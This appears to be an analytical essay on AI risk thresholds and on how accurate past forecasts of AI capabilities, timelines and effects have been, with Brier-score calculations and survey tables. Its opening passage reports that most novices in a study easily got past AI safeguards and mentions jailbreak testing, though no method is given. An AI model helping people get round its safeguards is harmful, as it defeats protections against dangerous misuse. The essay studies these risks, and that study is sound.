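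How much risk a dangerous capability creates depends on whether the safeguards hold. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of the novices with access to AI reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards of 2025. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though it is reporting on its own product.

### Triggers that need no test

Governments have often used training computation as a trigger instead. Peppin and colleagues (2025) mention the American executive order of 2023, since rescinded. It required developers to report to the government on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³.

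Computation has advantages as a trigger, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts and doesn't need an eight-week trial to measure it. But a fixed amount of computation produces more capability every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, so a rule with that cutoff would have missed some of the strongest models in the world.

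That is a good reason not to treat computation as a measure of danger, but it is a weaker objection to using a computation threshold to decide who must run tests, as long as regulators keep lowering it. The lower threshold for biological models was a sensible attempt to account for what a model is trained to do.

A date is even simpler to use, but it is riskier. If a legislature had trusted the median forecast and set a DNA screening law to take effect in 2030, the law would have come about five years after AI matched the virologists. Dates work better for scheduling tests. METR's post proposes laboratory trials every six months, partly because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release.

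### Can anyone rely on the thresholds?

Tests might miss a sudden jump. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with enough margin that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective computation. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to leave this margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. This is unsurprising, since Snell and colleagues' method could predict a capability across at most a 4.3-fold increase in computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

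The usual response is to act before the evidence is conclusive. In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the score of participants using Claude Opus 4 as 2.53 times the control group's. Anthropic had treated a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant risk. But the control group scored about 25%, so if scores were capped at 100%, no model could have produced more than about a fourfold improvement. Anthropic applied its stricter protections anyway, because it could no longer rule the danger out. This made up for a badly chosen threshold, but it depended on the company's willingness to be cautious.

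AI may also cross a threshold before anyone is ready, as it did with the virology test, and careful trials make this worse because they are slow. According to METR's post, the laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new leading models while the participants were at work. The post recommends building safeguards well before a trial shows they are needed, and accepting a few months of somewhat higher risk if the company can tighten the safeguards later. Accepting that risk makes sense for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights anybody can download, because the developer can't take those copies back.

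The hardest objection to answer is that companies write these rules and can change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons, saying the new wording better tracked the threat, and it has since judged that its strongest models fall short of the threshold. It made a larger change in February. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but it now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

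This argument is partly right, because the total risk depends on every developer and a threshold written in 2023 was bound to need correcting as evidence came in. Anthropic also publishes its changes and has given the power to approve outside reviewers to a trust that helps govern the company. But every company can make the argument about competitors, and if all of them accept it, no commitment will bind any of them once it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until that happens, whenever a company changes its definition of a threshold, outside reviewers could at least test new models against both the old and new versions and publish both results.

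## Which kind of forecast has been more accurate?

Nobody has yet compared the three kinds of forecast fairly. Forecasts of specific capabilities have a scored record, mostly from 2021 onwards, and it contains more underestimates of AI progress than overestimates. Forecasts of general AI have almost no scored record, because most of their dates are still in the future. Claims based on architecture rarely include a date or a probability.

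### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two forecasters' methods, both must predict whether the same event will happen by the same date. Otherwise both could be right, or both wrong, and we couldn't tell whose method was better.

Forecasts can be compared fairly only if the forecasters had the same information. One question in AI Digest's survey about AI progress in 2025 concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score was 55% when the survey opened and 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to Epoch AI, the organisers didn't update the figure until several weeks after release, so some people forecast from a much lower starting point than others.

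The question must also turn out to have a clear answer. One question in the same survey was whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category that April, so nobody could score the forecasts.

Finally, the scoring rule has to reward honesty. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast scores 1. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, skilled generalists had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The generalists' score is (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so both groups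 did badly.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 from reporting 0% or the 0.25 from reporting 50%. If the rule used the absolute difference between p and o instead, reporting 30% would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 0% would give 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating.

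*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes two skills needed for a good Brier score over many questions. Events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time, and events that happen should get higher probabilities than events that don't. A single question can't test the first skill, because events with a 2.3% chance still happen about one time in 43.

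### The record on specific capabilities

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores. The best model then got about 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters predicted that the best score a year later would be about 13%, but it was 50%. They were closer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, predicting 57% when the result was 67.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters were too low again in Steinhardt's follow-up for 2023, and that AI experts had expected even less progress than the forecasters did.

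The largest multi-year test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

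| Result | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **0.58** | **9.7%** | **0.82** |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individually neither beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the algorithm either. This is good evidence for checking a judgement against a trend line,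 though some of the questions were easy for the algorithm, including those about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly.

Forecasts made only one year ahead have done better. For AI Digest's survey, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
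| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Many people overestimated the SWE-bench score, reasoning that companies were working hard on the benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Those arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI was slightly puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%. On Cybench, some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

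The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the same mistake about SWE-bench. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the 65% figure depends on weighting each category of prediction equally. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% for 2025. Few capability forecasts in the record have proved too fast, but this one did.

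People who took the AI Digest survey were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was designed to avoid that bias. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff at AI companies, as well as superforecasters and the public. The experts have greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

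Newer forecasts from the panel have become outdated just as quickly. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

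Benjamin Todd, a panel member, made some of the same mistakes and explains two of them. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress, when for a steadily improving model, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

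Even after correcting the second mistake, a forecaster has to choose which score to extrapolate from. On the logistic scale from item response theory, FrontierMath scores rose by about 3.5 units during 2025 if the starting point is the 2% that forecasters first saw. Extending that rate for nine months gives 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for o3 in December 2024, and starting from 24%, the same calculation gives only 54%.

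### A prize problem fourteen years early

LEAP also asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median was 60%, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes to an unreleased model.

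The panel's forecast was right about the direction but badly wrong about the timing. A 60% forecast for something that happened gets a good score, 0.16, but this forecast covered 15 years and the event came after one. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% a year, since 1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06. A 6% forecast for the first year would score 0.88. Even the more optimistic quarter of the panel, at 81%, would have implied only about 10% for the first year. The experts may have expected the chance to rise over time, in which case their first-year forecast was lower still.

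Other forecasts were less accurate. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The two questions differ, because "substantially assist" is easier to satisfy than solving a problem outright, but that difference can hardly explain most of a 28-year error.

### Why timelines are hard to score

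Most timeline forecasts have moved earlier, sometimes by decades. Sarma and colleagues find this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: machines beat people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Researchers: machines could do every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
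| Metaculus: AGI | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Kokotajlo: Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

These revisions suggest that the old dates were too late, or that forecasters had been slow to react, but they don't show that the new dates are right. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now, so good forecasts should move in both directions about equally. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" after an earlier revision towards later dates. The forecasters' next two revisions were both towards earlier ones. A few revisions in one direction could still be chance, and the methods are less independent than they look, because everyone reacts to the same new models.

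The LEAP experts expect AGI much later. In spring 2026, their median forecast was 2050 for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. That date assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. On the same assumption, the median forecast was a 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall, which puts the even-odds date around 2057.

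A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 can't be checked until then, unless AGI arrives sooner. The probabilities for earlier years can be scored sooner, but the scores differ little even between people with very different views. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. If that doesn't happen, their squared error will be 0.01, and a complete sceptic's will be 0.

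One question from the 2022 tournament, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, could separate forecasters more sharply. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both below 0.01 if he doesn't. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 will be tested soon, provided nobody deliberately slows development. That condition could become an excuse later, so it would help to define now what counts as a slowdown.

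Accuracy on near-term questions doesn't show whose timeline to trust, either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the year's questions than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks. Perhaps people with different timelines mostly agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean.

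### Scoring claims about architecture

Many claims about what an architecture can't do have failed, but a list of settled cases will make arguments from architecture look less accurate than they are. A claim that a kind of system will never do X can be refuted at any time but never confirmed, so the list includes the claims that failed and leaves out those that have held up so far.

A claim can be scored once it has a test and a deadline. Gary Marcus's list of things AI wouldn't do in 2029 has both, and so does Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of even odds that AI will do a small business's taxes by 2028. It would be better still if sceptics gave probabilities. According to Todd, Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". That would score 0.98 if it meant a 1% chance and 0.64 if it meant 20%, but we can't tell which he meant. The forecaster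 also has to define the architecture beforehand, so that a later success can't be attributed to a different kind of system.

A comparison would also have to separate the effect of the architectural argument from that of the forecaster's other opinions. Someone who doubts language models because of their design also has opinions about spending and benchmarks. A clean test would ask the forecaster for one probability before considering the argument and another after, then compare their accuracy.

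### Did errors about capabilities become errors about effects?

The few resolved forecasting questions about AI's effects don't fit well with the idea that capabilities closely determine effects. If that were so, people who underestimated AI's abilities should have underestimated its effects by a similar amount.

| Forecasts | Capabilities | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Mostly close, some too low | Company revenue too low by nearly half; public concern three times too high |
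| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Too fast | OpenAI's revenue slightly too low |
| LEAP panel | Far too low in mathematics | AI-assisted work somewhat too low; no large change in GDP or jobs, as expected |

The median AI Digest forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Roughly 40% of the error came from old data. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error came from revenue growing faster than forecast.

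They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They forecast the benchmarks fairly well but underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

*AI 2027* overestimated AI capabilities in 2025 but slightly underestimated revenue, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI, which earned about $20 billion. The revenue gap was large by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and *AI 2027* had forecast $38 billion for the leading company. Customers evidently paid for AI that was weaker than the scenario had forecast for that stage.

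Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. This error is small compared with the one on FrontierMath, and it may not be a forecasting error, because researchers were less sure of the starting level than of the change. Their estimates for late 2024 ranged from 1.6% to 6.6%. Superforecasters' revenue forecast was also too low, though by much less than their mathematics forecasts. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

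Forecasters deserve little credit for getting GDP and employment right, because someone who ignored AI would also have predicted no large change yet. LEAP also has open questions on jobs, including what share of large technology companies' hires will have a year of experience or less. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects that share to stay near its current low level.

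Political effects have been even harder to forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that models would reason by writing notes to themselves. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical forecasts mostly held up and its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *AI 2027* likewise forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but China's leading developers still compete. Two scenarios led by the same forecaster are a small sample, but they are useful here because Kokotajlo got the capabilities roughly right, so most of the political errors must have come from inferring political effects from those capabilities.

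The early crossing of the virology threshold may be a similar case, since it doesn't seem to have raised forecasts of epidemic risk.

### A direct test

A direct test would ask how much better people forecast an effect once they know what AI can do. It could work like this:

1. Choose effects that will have clear answers within a year or two, such as the share of support requests that AI resolves at large companies.
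2. Ask forecasters for the probability of each effect, taking everything into account.
3. Ask the same people for the probability of each effect at several stated levels of capability, with a named test for each level.
4. At the deadline, establish which level AI reached, and score the forecast for that level against the original forecast.

Separate groups could forecast the same effects, each assuming either a date for AGI, a value of the Epoch index or a change of architecture, so that the organisers could compare the three approaches. In a stronger version, the organisers would give a randomly chosen half of the forecasters a model's actual test results before its release, because people told a result may reason differently from people asked to imagine it.

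The invented customer-support figures from the start show how big the benefit might be. The chance of the capability was 0.7, and the chance of the effect was 0.3 with the capability and 0.05 without it, or 0.225 overall. If these figures are exactly right, the overall forecast has an expected Brier score of

0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 0.174

and a forecaster who knows whether the capability arrived has an expected score of

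0.7 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.161

Knowing whether the capability arrives improves the score by only 0.013, or about 8%, even though the effect is six times as likely with the capability as without it, because most of the uncertainty is about what companies will do. On any one question, the better-informed forecast can easily score worse. If the capability arrives and the effect doesn't, for example, the better-informed forecast of 0.3 scores 0.09, while the other forecast, 0.225, scores 0.05. With these figures, it would take about 120 independent questions for the average improvement to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

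Nobody appears to have tested this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study with some of the elements such a test would need. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. According to the report, forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That figure must refer to the superforecasters or to a combined group, since the experts' median was already higher. The study shows how assuming a capability changes people's forecasts, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

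Karger and colleagues' survey and a later LEAP round come closer, because both collected forecasts of effects with and without an assumption of rapid AI progress. In the LEAP round, forecasters predicted how much money American chatbot users would want to give up AI for a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median of about $450 for 2026, and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. The 2030 forecasts can become a version of the test once the results are known, but only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored. GDP would be a poor outcome to test first, because economists' answers imply that knowing the scenario would remove only about 5% of their uncertainty about growth.

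### Many questions about one surprise

The requirement of 120 *independent* questions is hard to meet. Forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together, because one advance can raise scores on many tests. The tournament's four AI results all concern language models, and anyone who underestimated their progress was likely to miss all four. Epoch AI also notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlate quite closely with scores on the three other benchmarks in the AI Digest survey.

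Statisticians can estimate how much evidence such questions provide. If there are *n* questions and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Nobody has measured ρ for these forecasts, but if it were 0.5, the four tournament results would be worth 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent questions. The tournament, the panel and the AI Digest survey also overlap in time, and all three covered the period when reasoning models appeared. Much of the scored record therefore shows that forecasters missed one or two large developments, and it can't show whether they will underestimate the next one.

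Asking more questions about the same year wouldn't help much. With a correlation of just 0.1 between questions, 120 of them give about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above ten. The organisers would learn more by repeating a modest set every year and including effects that don't all depend on the same models or the same few companies.
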